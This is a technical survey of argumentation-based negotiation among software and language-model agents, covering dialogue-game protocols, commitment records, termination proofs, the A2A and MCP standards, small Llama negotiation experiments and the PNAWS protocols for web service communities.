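Agents may lack the facts they need to compare two offers, or the time to process them, and they may have no settled preferences about a product they have never seen. A game theorist can object that bargaining models already allow for this by assigning probabilities to unknowns such as the other side's deadline or patience.

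The objection is sound when the agents can list the possibilities beforehand. The airline's agent can assign probabilities to the traveller's limit because it knows that the limit is some amount of money. The mirror agent could not have assigned a probability to the value of a screw for hanging mirrors, because it did not know of that method. Pasquier and colleagues wrote in 2010 that no game-theoretic approach had yet dealt with agents that hold false beliefs, as the customer did about air fares.

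Preferences depend on beliefs more for some issues than for others. Rahwan and colleagues describe a buyer who values one brand of car highly because he thinks it is safer than the others. If he is wrong, his preferences do not reflect what he would gain from the car, and a model that treats them as fixed will help him buy the wrong car. By contrast, the traveller would rather pay $240 than $300 whatever she believes about aircraft. Once the two sides have settled the day, the baggage and the cancellation terms, they still have to haggle over the price, because arguing can increase the total gain from a deal but offers no obvious way to divide it.

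An agent usually has to reveal something about itself to have a belief corrected, and this can weaken its position. Human negotiators disclose as little as they can. Supporters of interest-based negotiation reply that an agent can explain its goal and still keep its limit secret, as the customer did when she told the seller about the conference but not about her budget.

This reply is only partly convincing, because goals can reveal limits. If the traveller's agent explains that she has to be in Lisbon by Monday morning, the airline's agent learns that she cannot wait for a cheaper flight later in the week, and it may hold out for more. Her agent would do better to reveal that she could fly on Saturday, which helps the airline fill an empty seat without making her look desperate. An agent therefore has to choose carefully what to disclose. Parsons and colleagues let agents withhold the reasoning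 behind a request when sending it is against their interests. Agents may also lie, which is a problem for any system that relies on reasons.

Threats raise a different problem, because they can succeed without correcting any belief about the thing under negotiation. The robot with the camera may agree to a deal to save its lens and end up worse off than if the two robots had never met. In Kraus and colleagues' example of a labour dispute, management threatens to lay off workers if the union insists on a wage increase. If higher wages really would make the layoffs necessary, the union learns something useful about the firm's finances, but management could make the same threat when it can afford the increase and is merely willing to punish the union for asking, in which case the union learns only about management's intentions.

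A designer can respond by banning threats or by letting agents track who makes them. Jennings and colleagues point out that constant threats may bring short-term gains but are a poor strategy for an agent that will deal with the same group again. Threats also occur outside argumentation. In repeated games, a player can threaten another without words by punishing it for failing to cooperate. The argument by Rahwan and colleagues is therefore best read as supporting informative reasons, not threats. A high rate of agreement among agents that use threats would not be evidence that the agreements are good.

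Agents also need time to build, send and check reasons. Jennings and colleagues argue that guessing what to offer next after every refusal that comes without a reason can take even longer, but they concede in a footnote that a badly designed system could prolong a negotiation while the agents debate the merits of each argument. Arguing is most likely to be worth the time when the agents have a real conflict to resolve. Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009) found in simulations that arguing brought smaller benefits when the agents had more resources.

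Van Veenen and Prakken offer a proof that arguing about rejections can make negotiation more efficient. Without arguments, an agent may make any offer that fits the original request and that it has not made before. When agents can argue, a successfully defended reason for a rejection also rules out every offer that conflicts with it. If Paul had shown that French cars were unsafe, Olga could not then have offered him a Renault. Arguing therefore never raises the maximum number of offers before a given deal, and sometimes lowers it.

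But the proof counts only offers, not the moves spent arguing. In the car sale without reasons, Paul and Olga agree on an Audi after seven moves. When they give reasons, they make eighteen moves before Olga can make her second offer. Because Paul loses the argument, it does not rule out any cars, and the remaining negotiation can be as long as before. He may still get a car that suits him better, because he no longer rejects French cars for a reason he cannot defend.

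The argument might also never end, because the same protocol lets Olga keep asking Paul to justify each new premise. Van Veenen and Prakken regard this as a strength, because people in real disputes consult databases, ask for advice and make new observations, so a further question may bring out something new. But it is a serious defect for a trip service that needs replies within ten seconds.

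## Dialogue rules that govern an argument between agents

Olga could keep asking Paul for reasons because the rules of their exchange allowed it. Under other rules, she might have had to stop after one question or defend her own doubts. Researchers usually write such rules as a dialogue game, in which every message is a move and each move limits what the other side may do next. Unlike games in game theory, dialogue games have no payoffs and often no winner or loser. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, McBurney and Parsons (2009) explain that designers of software agents adopted it because general-purpose agent languages allow so many messages at every turn that the number of possible conversations explodes. A dialogue game narrows the choice to a few messages.

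### Moves, replies and the commitment record

A move combines a type, such as "challenge", with a topic, such as "the Sunday flight is reliable", so the same types of move work for any subject. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) compares the main persuasion games and lists the moves that most of them share. Each agent has a public record of the statements it has committed itself to.

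| Move | Effect on the speaker's record | Usual replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assert a statement | Adds the statement | Challenge it, assert the opposite, or accept it |
| Challenge a statement | None | Justify the statement or withdraw it |
| Justify a statement | Adds the premises | Challenge or accept a premise; in some games, attack with a counterargument |
| Accept a statement | Adds the statement | None |
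| Withdraw a statement | Removes the statement | None |

Negotiation adds requests and offers. *Logic-based Agent Communication Protocols*, by Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, gives a small protocol in which an agent that receives a request may accept, refuse or challenge it. Accepting or refusing ends the dialogue. After a challenge, the requesting agent has to justify its request, and the other agent then has the same three choices.

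Suppose the airline's agent is trying to sell the Sunday flight, and the traveller's agent is trying to avoid delays. The game uses the moves in the table and lets an agent make more than one move per turn.

| Step | Move | What the rules allow next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Airline asserts that the Sunday flight is reliable. | Traveller may challenge this, assert the opposite or accept it. |
| 2 | Traveller challenges the claim. | Airline must justify the claim or withdraw it. |
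| 3 | Airline justifies it: the flight landed on time on 19 of its last 20 trips. | Traveller may challenge or accept the figure, or attack the claim. |
| 4 | Traveller accepts the figure. | Traveller may continue its turn. |
| 5 | Traveller attacks: the flight is not reliable, because fog delayed half its trips last winter. | Airline may challenge or accept the point about fog, attack in return, or withdraw its claim. |
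| 6 | Airline accepts the point about fog. | Airline may continue its turn. |
| 7 | Airline withdraws its claim. | The dialogue ends. |

The withdrawal at step 7 is a late answer to the challenge at step 2. Many games let an agent postpone a reply, or go back and try a different one. At the end, both records contain the punctuality figure and the point about fog, and the traveller's also contains the statement that the flight is not reliable. To dispute the punctuality figure later, the traveller's agent must first publicly withdraw its acceptance.

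A commitment record binds an agent to its public statements, which may differ from its beliefs. In Prakken's example, an accused man defends his innocence in court though he knows he is guilty. The rules may, for example, require an agent's commitments to stay consistent or let the other side use any of them as a premise. Rahwan and colleagues point out that a log of messages is not enough for this, because it stores what the agents sent without attaching any consequences.

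Dialogue games differ in how much they require of agents. In McBurney and Parsons' game, Fatio, an agent can question or challenge a statement. Either move obliges the other agent to justify the statement at once, but an agent that challenges must also be ready to defend its doubt. In a game that the philosopher J. D. Mackenzie published in 1979, silence implies consent, so an assertion goes into both agents' records and stays in the listener's until the listener challenges it. Some games switch speakers after every move, and others let an agent continue until it is winning.

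### When the dialogue ends

An argument over a single claim can end when the supporter withdraws the claim or the opponent accepts it, but neither has to happen. Prakken notes that endless questioning like Olga's is often possible unless the rules restrict where premises may come from.

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, prove that dialogues end under the following protocol. One agent asks whether a statement is true. The other asserts it, asserts the opposite or says that it cannot answer. The first agent accepts the answer if it can and otherwise challenges it. The second must then give the premises that support its answer, and the first accepts or challenges each one. No agent may repeat a move, and every premise must come from the speaker's knowledge base.

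Eventually the second agent can support a premise only with the premise itself. Challenging that premise again would repeat an earlier move, so the dialogue stops. If the knowledge base contains n statements, the first agent can make at most n + 1 challenges, one against the original answer and one against each statement.

The proof guarantees that the dialogue will end, but the agents may still disagree when it does. If the first agent has a stronger argument against the answer, it can accept every premise it hears and still reject the conclusion. The proof also depends on the fixed knowledge base. A language-model agent can keep writing new premises, so the ban on repetition would not be enough to end the dialogue, and a designer would have to limit the number of moves or the time.

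### Public protocol and private strategy

At step 1 in the example, the traveller's agent has three legal replies. The protocol, which both sides know, lists them. The agent's strategy, which only its owner needs to know, picks one. Endriss and colleagues write both as if-then rules. A protocol rule might be:

request → accept, refuse or challenge

A strategy has similar rules with private conditions attached. Suppose the airline's agent asks for a certain fare and the traveller's agent follows these two rules:

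request, and the fare is below $300 → accept

request, and the fare is above $350 → refuse

To check this strategy before any dialogue begins, Endriss and colleagues delete the private conditions, leaving "request → accept or refuse". The protocol allows both replies, so the agent will never answer a request illegally. The traveller could show the shortened rule to the airline without revealing either price.

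However, if the airline asks for $320, neither rule applies and the agent says nothing. It makes no illegal move, so it obeys the protocol in a weak sense, but it fails the stronger requirement to reply whenever it should. Nobody can detect this gap in advance without seeing the hidden prices. Whether the gap matters depends on the game. In a Dutch auction, where the auctioneer lowers the price until somebody bids, silence is an acceptable way to decline, but under Mackenzie's rules it would count as agreement.

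An outsider can check every message in the dialogue against the protocol, because the rules cover only the messages, but cannot observe an agent's strategy. If the traveller's agent refuses $360, it sends the same message whether its limit is $350 or it is bluffing with a limit of $400.

Some protocols have rules that are impossible to check because they refer to what agents think. In FIPA's agent language, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes it, wants the other to believe it, and thinks that the other has no opinion on it yet. As McBurney and Parsons observe, a clever enough agent can fake any state of mind that the rules require. The condition that the listener has no opinion yet also rules out giving a password, since the listener already knows the right answer.

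*Analysis of Dialogical Argumentation via Finite State Machines* (Hunter, 2014) presents a program that maps every state a dialogue can reach. Each state has a public part, which records the moves made so far, and a private part for each agent. In one example, an agent can argue for either of two goals but not both, and its opponent has a counterargument only to the first. The rules allow the agent to open with either goal, but only the second wins. The program finds the winning opening by working backwards from the possible endings. This requires access to the opponent's private arguments, which a real agent would have to guess.

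### Thirteen requirements for a protocol

In 2002 Peter McBurney, Simon Parsons and Michael Wooldridge proposed thirteen properties that a dialogue protocol should have. McBurney and Parsons, in *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, explain each in a sentence or two. They fall into six groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Serving the participants | A stated purpose for the dialogue; room for each agent's own aims |
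| Equal access | Open to any qualified and willing agent; rules known in advance; equal treatment, or openly stated differences |
| Checkable reasoning | An explicit theory of argument; rules that refer only to observable messages |
| Reaching an end | Moves that help to resolve the dialogue; no deadlocks or endless cycles; limits on disruption |
| Changing one's mind | Freedom to revise preferences and withdraw commitments |
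| Low cost | Simple moves and rules; little computation |

The requirements for a protocol deliberately omit resemblance to human conversation, because agents may hold dialogues that people could not, such as negotiations with thousands of others at once. They also omit the rationality of agents, because nobody could verify it.

The three researchers applied the list to several published protocols and to FIPA's language, and found that each fell short to some extent. A weakness of Fatio, which came later, is that its formal definition of "assert" refers to what the speaker wants the others to believe, which no observer can check.

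It is hard to limit disruption while leaving agents free to change their minds. Suppose the traveller's agent accepts a fare of $300 and withdraws a minute later, having learned that the conference has moved to another week. Agents are allowed to withdraw for cases like this. Another agent accepts $300 and withdraws, then accepts $295 and withdraws again, so that the airline keeps holding a seat while the agent shops elsewhere. The two agents' records look the same after the first withdrawal, and rules based only on observable messages cannot take motive into account. A ban on withdrawals would stop the second agent but leave the first with a useless ticket, and a cancellation fee would charge them both. McBurney and Parsons accept that the right to withdraw may come with conditions and that the appropriate balance will differ between applications.

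The argument is less convincing that any deal between free and willing agents will be Pareto optimal. A deal is Pareto optimal if no agent could do better without another doing worse. But an agent accepts a deal because it is better than no deal, so both sides may have missed one that they would have preferred.

### What today's agent standards specify

Language-model agents now have two widely used communication standards. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to outside tools, and Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents from different makers work together.

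A2A, now at version 1.0, defines four kinds of object, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees both standards:

- An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history.
- A Message consists of parts, which may be text, raw data, a link or structured data.
- An Artifact is what the task produces.

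An agent publishes a card describing itself at a standard address on its site, where other agents can find it. The card may be signed, which helps prove who issued it but not that the description is true. A client then sends a message and follows the task through states such as submitted, working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. The client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* listed negotiation among the protocol's aims, but this meant agreeing on whether to exchange text, files or structured data, not on the terms of a deal.

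The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has moved further away from long conversations. On 28 July 2026 the project released a version with a stateless core, which uses separate requests and responses instead of the continuing two-way connection of earlier versions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project also moved tasks from the core to an optional extension. These changes suit the standard's purpose, which Jones (2026) emphasises in *MCP Is Growing Up* has not changed. But agents need a record of who has committed to what when they argue, and developers who want one have to build it themselves.

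Neither standard defines what counts as a good reason or a legal reply to one. If the traveller's agent sent an A2A message challenging the airline's claim about punctuality, the airline's agent could answer with a discount on hotel rooms, and the reply would still be a valid message.

### Adding negotiation rules to the messages

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) expresses classical bargaining and auction rules as formats for A2A messages. It also describes a program that sits between the agents and checks their messages. The program returns a message to its sender if, for example, the turn number is wrong or the offer comes after the deadline. If a message is legal but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, the program delivers it with a warning.

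In the first experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Both get 200 points if each takes all of the good it prefers, but only 150, or 75% of the possible total, if they split everything evenly. The agents negotiated under one of three conditions: in free conversation, with the bargaining rules, or with the rules and the checking program. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two small Llama models from Meta, both much less capable than today's leading models.

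| | Free conversation | Rules | Rules and checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B: agreements | 90% (about 97% after correction) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: value of deals, as share of maximum | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B: agreements | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B: value of deals, as share of maximum | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

The researchers corrected the figure after reading the smaller model's three failed conversations. In two of them the agents had agreed, but the scoring program did not count the agreement because they had not written "ACCEPT" in the expected place. After this correction, the rules added one agreement in 30 for the smaller model and two in 30 for the larger one, whose failures the researchers did not check in the same way. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

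The value of the deals is more informative. In the basic version of the task, both models did about as well in free conversation as an even split would. They agreed willingly but still missed deals that would have been better for both sides, contrary to McBurney and Parsons' argument. The rules helped the larger model find better deals but made little difference to the smaller one. The checking program mainly made the value of the deals more uniform, nearly halving the spread for the smaller model but reducing it only slightly for the larger one.

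The second experiment was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so the bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. Both models gave the item to the right bidder in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was the true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1's matched the true value only once and ranged from 75 to 100.

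Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism designed to reward honesty does not make every model honest. The untruthful bids probably cost the smaller model nothing, because the next bidder valued the item at only 65, which any bid from 75 to 100 would have beaten. The checking program ran throughout, but there was no violation for it to detect, since a bid of 75 is as legal as a bid of 90. The researchers could recognise the untruthful bids only because they had written the true values into the agents' private instructions, which an outside observer of a real auction would not see.

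The third experiment failed. Three agents had to divide five tasks among themselves within six rounds, each knowing only its own costs. They reached agreement in one of 24 trials. The researchers then used up their daily quota of calls to the model and never ran the versions with rules and checks. A programming error had also given the "unstructured" agents the strict message format meant only for the others, and the researchers had not saved the conversations. The low rate of agreement could be due to the message format, the difficulty of getting three agents to agree, or the weakness of the model.

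Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026), in *LLM-X*, revive the contract net for personal assistants that act for different people. Gateways check the format of every message. The agent that calls for proposals follows one of three policies for how long to wait. It may close early, take the first valid offer, or collect all offers before choosing.

Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the system with 5, 9 and 12 bidders in runs of two minutes to twelve hours. Under the early-closing policy, the average delay rose from 1–3 milliseconds with five bidders to 5–7 with twelve. The tests show that the system can deliver messages quickly and keep running for hours. Lorenzoni and colleagues present them as the first large-scale evaluation of negotiation by language models, but the bidders were short Python scripts. Language models usually need far longer than a few milliseconds to write an offer, and the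 tests did not measure how well they negotiate through the system.

Neither system lets agents attack or justify a claim. The Oxford format comes closest, because an agent that rejects an offer and leaves has to include a reason code, but the other agent has no move for challenging it. Adding one would not be difficult, because the checking program can enforce a rule such as "After a challenge, the next message must be a justification or a withdrawal." The program could confirm that the airline's agent had replied with a message labelled "justification", but not that the text supported the claim. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checks cannot detect manipulation in ordinary language if the message has the right form. Checking the reasoning as well would require a shared formal language, such as the Horn clauses that Bentahar and colleagues use, or a judge that both sides trust.

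## What a community of web services is and what its members must agree on

Bentahar and colleagues designed their agents to argue about the terms on which a web service joins a community. A community is a group of web services that perform the same function under a common manager. For example, a trip-planning service can send a request to the manager of a flight-booking community, and the manager passes it to one of the members. The trip-planning service only has to find the community, and it can leave the choice of airline until it has a seat to book.

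### Three definitions

Benatallah, Sheng and Dumas (2003), describing a system called SELF-SERV, used "community" to mean a collection of services with the same function but different providers and quality. Medjahed and Bouguettaya (2005), in *A Dynamic Foundational Architecture for Semantic Web Services*, applied the term to services that share a domain of interest. Limam and Akaichi (2011), in *Managing and Querying Web Services Communities*, illustrate this broader sense with public agencies that set up a community for the healthcare benefits of senior citizens. Members of such a community can do quite different things, and a service can belong to several communities at once. Maamar, Lahkim and colleagues (2007), in *Web Services Communities*, define a community as a way to describe a desired function, such as flight booking, without naming any service that performs it.

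The definitions differ on which services can be members. A travel community in Medjahed and Bouguettaya's sense could include both flight and hotel services, even though they could not replace each other. Under the other two definitions, flight and hotel services would need separate communities. Maamar and colleagues differ from Benatallah's group mainly in putting the description first, which suits their design because a community exists before it has any members.

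In the argumentation proposal, a community consists of a function f, a lead service that manages the community, and a set of member services that all perform f. The set may start empty and can change at any time, but the function stays fixed, and a member that stops performing it must leave.

### The lead service

The original papers call the lead service the master and the members slaves. Maamar and colleagues describe two ways to appoint a lead service. A designer can write a program that only manages the community, or the members can choose one of themselves, by election or by finding a volunteer. A member cannot work in composite services while it leads, so the others have to compensate it, and regular elections spread the burden. The 2007 design uses the separate program because otherwise the flight services would need management software as well as their booking software.

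A special program has no bookings of its own to win, but its interests still differ from the members'. In a later chapter with the same main title, Maamar, Thiran and Bentahar (2010) measure a community's performance over a period as

performance = income − rewards,

where the income comes from work in composite services and the rewards are what the community spends on attracting and keeping good members. A lead service that tries to raise this figure will want to pay each member no more than it has to.

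### From founding to dissolution

To set up a community, a designer first ties its function to an ontology, a shared vocabulary that programs can read, because providers may use different names for the same function, such as "FlightBooking" and "FlightReservation". The designer then puts the lead service into operation.

The lead service then looks for members by regularly checking registries for new or changed services. When it finds one with the right function, it contacts the provider. It offers a reward for joining and can add reasons, for example that existing members get a lot of work or that the community responds quickly to users. Before admitting a service, it checks credentials such as the service's advertised quality and its protection against attacks.

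When a trip service requests a flight, the lead service selects a member through the contract-net protocol. Its call for bids includes the client's conditions, such as a maximum cost and response time. Maamar and colleagues built a small prototype of this step in 2007, with a lead service and four weather-forecast services, each able to work in two composite services at a time. One was already working in two and did not respond to the call. The other three were available, and the lead service chose the one that responded first.

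If the chosen member fails, another can take over. For the trip with a $600 budget and a 25-second limit, suppose flight service A fails after two seconds. Flight service B needs another 20 seconds, which leaves three for hotel service C, which needs two. B and C together cost $550, so the trip service still gets its booking. In Maamar and colleagues' 2010 chapter, the time for such a replacement counts towards the community's response time.

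The lead service can also ask a member to leave if its function has changed or if it has repeatedly failed to do its work. The 2010 chapter adds a third reason, that the member exaggerated its quality to get more jobs.

Finally, the designer can dissolve the community at the lead service's request. The designer sets two thresholds in advance, one for the number of members and one for the number of requests that arrive over a certain period. Both numbers have to fall below their thresholds, because a small community with plenty of work is worth keeping. The 2007 paper distinguishes four situations:

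| Members | Work in composite services | Assessment | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few | A lot | Efficient | Keep the members and invite more |
| Many | Little | Poor | Expel members that take part little and invite others |
| Few | Little | Very poor | Dissolve the community |
| Many | A lot | Desired | Carry on as before |

After a dissolution, the members receive invitations to other communities with a similar function.

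The action taken when a large community has little work could affect the wrong services. A member may do few jobs because it is slow or expensive, because few clients came, or because the lead service kept giving the jobs to other services. These causes can't be told apart by the number of jobs alone.

### Why members both compete and cooperate

Members compete for the same jobs but also need each other, a mixture that Maamar and colleagues call "coopetition". They compare it to a shopping mall where several shops sell the same goods. Each shop wants the sale for itself, but together they attract more customers. Similarly, a flight service that is sometimes out of order disrupts a trip less if another member can take over the booking. Clients then have more reason to use the community, which brings work to all its members.

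The two motives can conflict. A member that steps in for a rival gets the job the rival has lost, so it may benefit when its rivals occasionally fail, as long as the clients do not move to another community. In 2007, Maamar and colleagues warned that some members might go further and advertise misleading figures to get more work, or tamper with other members' data.

### The membership contract

In SELF-SERV, services could join a community, leave it and come back at any time, so there was little to negotiate. A community that pays rewards and vouches for its members' quality needs firmer commitments. The contract between a lead service and a new member covers six terms, shown here with invented figures for a flight service:

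| Term | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Initial reward | The community pays the service $100 for joining. |
| Guaranteed participation rate | The service gets at least 10 jobs a month. |
| Duration | The contract runs for six months. |
| Quality to maintain | The service confirms 95% of bookings within five seconds. |
| Leaving conditions | The service gives 30 days' notice. |
| Penalties | The service repays half the reward if it leaves early, and the community pays $5 for every job it fails to provide. |

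The terms depend on each other. A large reward is a risk for the community if the service can leave the next day, and a promise of ten jobs is worth little if there is no penalty for breaking it. The agents can therefore trade one term for another. A service that needs work more than cash could accept a smaller reward in exchange for a higher participation rate.

### Starvation, lack of competition and unfairness

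Bentahar, Maamar and colleagues (2008), in *Agent-based communities of web services*, argue that fixed rules leave three problems unsolved:

- **Starvation:** services refuse every opportunity to join a community.
- **Lack of competition:** services join any community without being selective.
- **Unfairness:** the lead service always selects the same members for composite services, out of many.

The proposed solution gives each service an agent that can persuade and negotiate. In an example of starvation, a community offers a service a reward of 100 and a participation range of 10 to 20. The service refuses because its rule requires more. If other communities make similar offers, it will never join one.

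To test this, suppose that the reward is in dollars, that the range means jobs per month, and that the service earns $5 per job. In the first month, the offer is worth between

100 + 5 × 10 = $150 and 100 + 5 × 20 = $200.

Suppose also that joining would mean giving up other business worth $195, and that the service will join only if it expects to earn at least that much. It has no information about the community, so it counts on only the ten jobs at the bottom of the range. It values the offer at $150 and refuses.

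A service that stays out of every community may be making the right decision, and it is not starving if it does better alone. Starvation is a problem only when the service and the community miss a deal that both would have preferred. In *Analyzing communities vs. single agent-based Web services*, Khosravifar, Bentahar and colleagues (2010) treat the benefit of joining as an open question and use a reputation model and simulations to find when a single service gains from it.

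If the community can offer more, the service will reach that deal with a plain counter-offer. It can ask for a reward of $145, or leave the reward at $100 and ask for 19 guaranteed jobs. Either contract is worth $195 to it, and the lead service may find it easy to grant the extra jobs if it has plenty of requests to hand out. The service in the example gets stuck because its rule allows it only to accept or refuse. A fixed rule could also have it ask for what is missing after refusing, and this would require no reasons.

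Counter-offers fail if the lead service will not raise the reward and cannot guarantee more than ten jobs because it does not know how many clients will come. But it may have records showing that new members have always received 19 or 20 jobs a month. If the other service believes these records, it will value the original offer at $195 or more and accept, even though neither side has changed the terms or its own rule. This is the example's strongest case for giving reasons, because the obstacle was a mistaken estimate.

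Even here, the lead service could offer to pay $5 for every job short of 19. If its records are accurate, the promise should cost it almost nothing, and the service would not have to trust the records. If the lead service refuses to make this promise, the service has some reason to doubt the records. But the lead service may have a good reason to refuse, because a bad month could leave all its members short of work at once and it could not pay them all. In that case, its records are the best it can offer.

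Lack of competition is easier to fix. A service that now accepts every offer could instead wait until it has several and take the best one, or refuse those below a minimum. Published figures would be enough for it to compare the communities. It would also have to count its existing commitments, since a service that can handle two jobs at a time cannot promise to be available to five communities.

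Fixed rules unfairly favour one member when demand is low enough for that member to do all the work. If four flight services compete for one booking at a time and the lead service always takes the fastest, the same service will win every time. But in the weather prototype, the fully booked service did not bid, so the job went to another.

Taking turns would end this immediately, because each of the four would get ten of the 40 bookings. But a trip service that needs confirmation within ten seconds can't use a flight service that takes 20, even if it is that service's turn. The lead service can avoid this problem by rotating only among the bids that meet the client's conditions. It can also give each job to the eligible member furthest behind its guaranteed participation rate, which would help the community keep its contracts. Neither rule requires any argument, and both are compatible with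 the contract net. Limam and Akaichi list fairness as a possible criterion for choosing among bids, alongside quality, availability and cost.

But a rota cannot decide who is eligible. Suppose the lead service passes over a member because its bookings were late last month, and the member can show that a network fault caused the delays. They disagree about a fact, as the lead service and the applicant did over arguments A, B and C, and a rota cannot settle that. They may also disagree about what is fair. For example, a member that has paid for faster machines can object that equal turns give it no return on that expense.

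Giving reasons therefore matters less than the three problems suggest. It can correct a mistaken estimate of what membership is worth or justify an exception to a rule that usually works. In both cases, the other side has to believe the evidence, which is harder when the agent presenting it stands to gain.

### Later work

Later research on communities relied mostly on game theory. Maamar and colleagues' 2010 chapter uses the contract net to distribute work and mentions argumentation in one sentence, as a more advanced alternative. A large part of the chapter concerns competition between communities with the same function, which need to attract both clients and members. It proposes several measures for comparing them, as part of a reputation system. Two of these matter especially to a provider looking for a community to join. Selectivity is the number of requests per member, and market share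 is a community's share of all the members in the competing communities. With invented figures for two flight-booking communities:

| | Members | Requests per month | Selectivity | Market share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern | 10 | 2,000 | 200 | 25% |
| Southern | 30 | 3,000 | 100 | 75% |

Southern is larger, which may attract more clients, but Northern has twice as much work per member. The chapter therefore describes market share as having both benefits and drawbacks for providers.

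Selectivity is a reliable guide to a newcomer's workload only if the lead service shares out requests evenly, as the chapter assumes. Northern might give 1,100 requests to one favourite and 100 to each of the other nine members. Its selectivity would still be 200, but a newcomer would probably get no more work there than in Southern. The chapter mentions a fairness measure but does not define it.

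Khosravifar and colleagues (2011) treat admission as a game between the lead service, which represents the community, and a group of agents that provide information services. *Agent-based game-theoretic model for collaborative web services* also analyses inviting and leaving as strategic choices. In these models, a service joins without needing to be persuaded if its expected gain is large enough.

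*To compete or cooperate?* (2014) applies the same approach to services already inside a community, which choose between competing and cooperating. In simulations, its strategy outperformed existing competitive strategies and a random mix of competition and cooperation. The further a service departed from the strategy, the less it gained. However, a random mix is a weak baseline, and the simulation's designers chose what the services could gain or lose.

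Bouchaala, Sellami and colleagues applied the idea to registries, grouping them into communities to make searching them faster. In *Dynamic formation of service communities in the cloud*, Bentahar, Estrada and colleagues (2017) studied how communities form among cloud services that have incomplete information.

No independent firms are known to have run their services in a community of the kind that Bentahar and Maamar proposed. SELF-SERV and WS-CatalogNet, a similar system for product catalogues, gave developers tools for building simpler communities, but the evidence for the later designs comes from prototypes and simulations. In the design that Maamar and colleagues published, lead services were supposed to find new members in registries, but the UDDI Business Registry had closed the year before publication.

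## How a service negotiates its membership, step by step

A lead service has found a flight service in a registry and wants to recruit it. To settle the contract, the two agents need rules for inviting, offering, doubting and refusing. Bentahar and colleagues published such rules in 2007 as PNAWS (Persuasion/Negotiation for Agent-Based Web Services), followed in 2008 by a second protocol, PNP-CWS. Both protocols combine small dialogue games in which an agent's reply depends on what it can prove from its own knowledge base.

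### The 2007 protocol

PNAWS has seven moves: assert, accept, refuse, challenge, justify, attack and defend. The rules do not depend on an agent's role. A lead service can use them to recruit a newcomer, a newcomer can use them to apply, and two members can use them to decide which one will work in a composite service.

A conversation begins with the entry game, in which one agent asserts a proposition p, an invitation to talk. Let K be the listener's knowledge base. K ⊢ p means that the listener can build an argument for p from K, and K ⊬ p means that it cannot. The rules for its reply are:

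K ⊢ p or K ⊬ ¬p → accept

K ⊢ ¬p → refuse

A flight service that knows nothing about the community has no argument against the invitation, so it accepts, which commits it only to a conversation. A service that has had bad experiences with communities may be able to build such an argument, in which case it refuses.

The lead service then plays the defence game. It gives an argument with support H and conclusion h, for example that the flight service should join because members get a lot of work and the community answers its clients quickly. The flight service has three possible replies:

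| Reply | Condition in words | Condition in symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | It can prove every premise itself. | K ⊢ x for every x in H |
| Challenge | It cannot prove every premise, and it cannot disprove any. | K ⊬ x for some x in H, and K ⊬ ¬x for every x in H |
| Attack | It can disprove the conclusion or a relevant premise. | K ⊢ ¬h, or K ⊢ ¬x for some relevant x in H |

After a challenge, the lead service must justify what it said, and the flight service applies the same three tests to the justification. An agent that is attacked also applies these tests, but it has a fourth option, to refuse.

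The condition for refusing is badly defined. Bentahar and colleagues intend refusal for an agent that has ¬h in its knowledge base but cannot attack because it has no argument for ¬h. But under their definition, any statement in the knowledge base forms an argument with itself as both support and conclusion, so an agent that is allowed to refuse can always attack as well.

The games fit together according to a short grammar, in which a semicolon means "followed by":

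PNAWS = entry game ; defence game ; REPLY

REPLY = acceptance, CHALLENGE and ATTACK, in any combination

CHALLENGE = challenge game ; justification game ; (REPLY or refusal)

ATTACK = attack game ; (REPLY or refusal)

REPLY appears inside CHALLENGE and ATTACK, so a challenge can lead to an attack, the attack to another challenge, and so on. "In any combination" means an agent can play one, two or all three options at once, which gives seven possibilities. If the lead service gives three reasons for joining, the flight service can accept one, ask for evidence of another and attack the third in the same turn.

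Bentahar and Labban (2009), in *An Argumentation-Driven Model for Flexible and Efficient Persuasive Negotiation*, show how quickly such an exchange can branch. Their protocol is general-purpose but uses almost the same games as PNAWS. In a run of their program, one agent offers p and the other refuses. The first defends p with three statements, a, b and c. The second accepts c and attacks a and b with three statements. The first attacks all three. The second challenges two of these replies and attacks the third, so the first agent has two claims to justify and another to defend. After several more turns, the second agent accepts p.

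To limit this, the protocols do not let an agent make the same move or use the same argument twice in one conversation. As in the protocol of Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, this rule ends the conversation only if the agents eventually run out of new moves and arguments.

### Offers become a separate move

PNAWS has no move for making an offer, but a service can make an offer through an assertion and a counter-offer through an attack. This keeps the list of moves short but makes it harder to tell persuasion from negotiation. If the flight service "attacks" an offer of ten jobs a month, it may be disputing the lead service's facts or only asking for more jobs. If it "accepts" the offer, it may be agreeing to a deal or admitting that something is true.

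In PNP-CWS, Bentahar and colleagues made the offer a separate move. The protocol has five games: entry, offer, challenge, justification and attack. The offer game, in which an agent proposes terms such as a reward and a participation rate, replaces the defence game. Agents can challenge or attack offers as well as statements.

The only legal answer to a challenge is a justification, which an agent can give only if it can build an argument for what it said. Bentahar and colleagues treat this condition as always met, because an agent should not say anything it cannot support.

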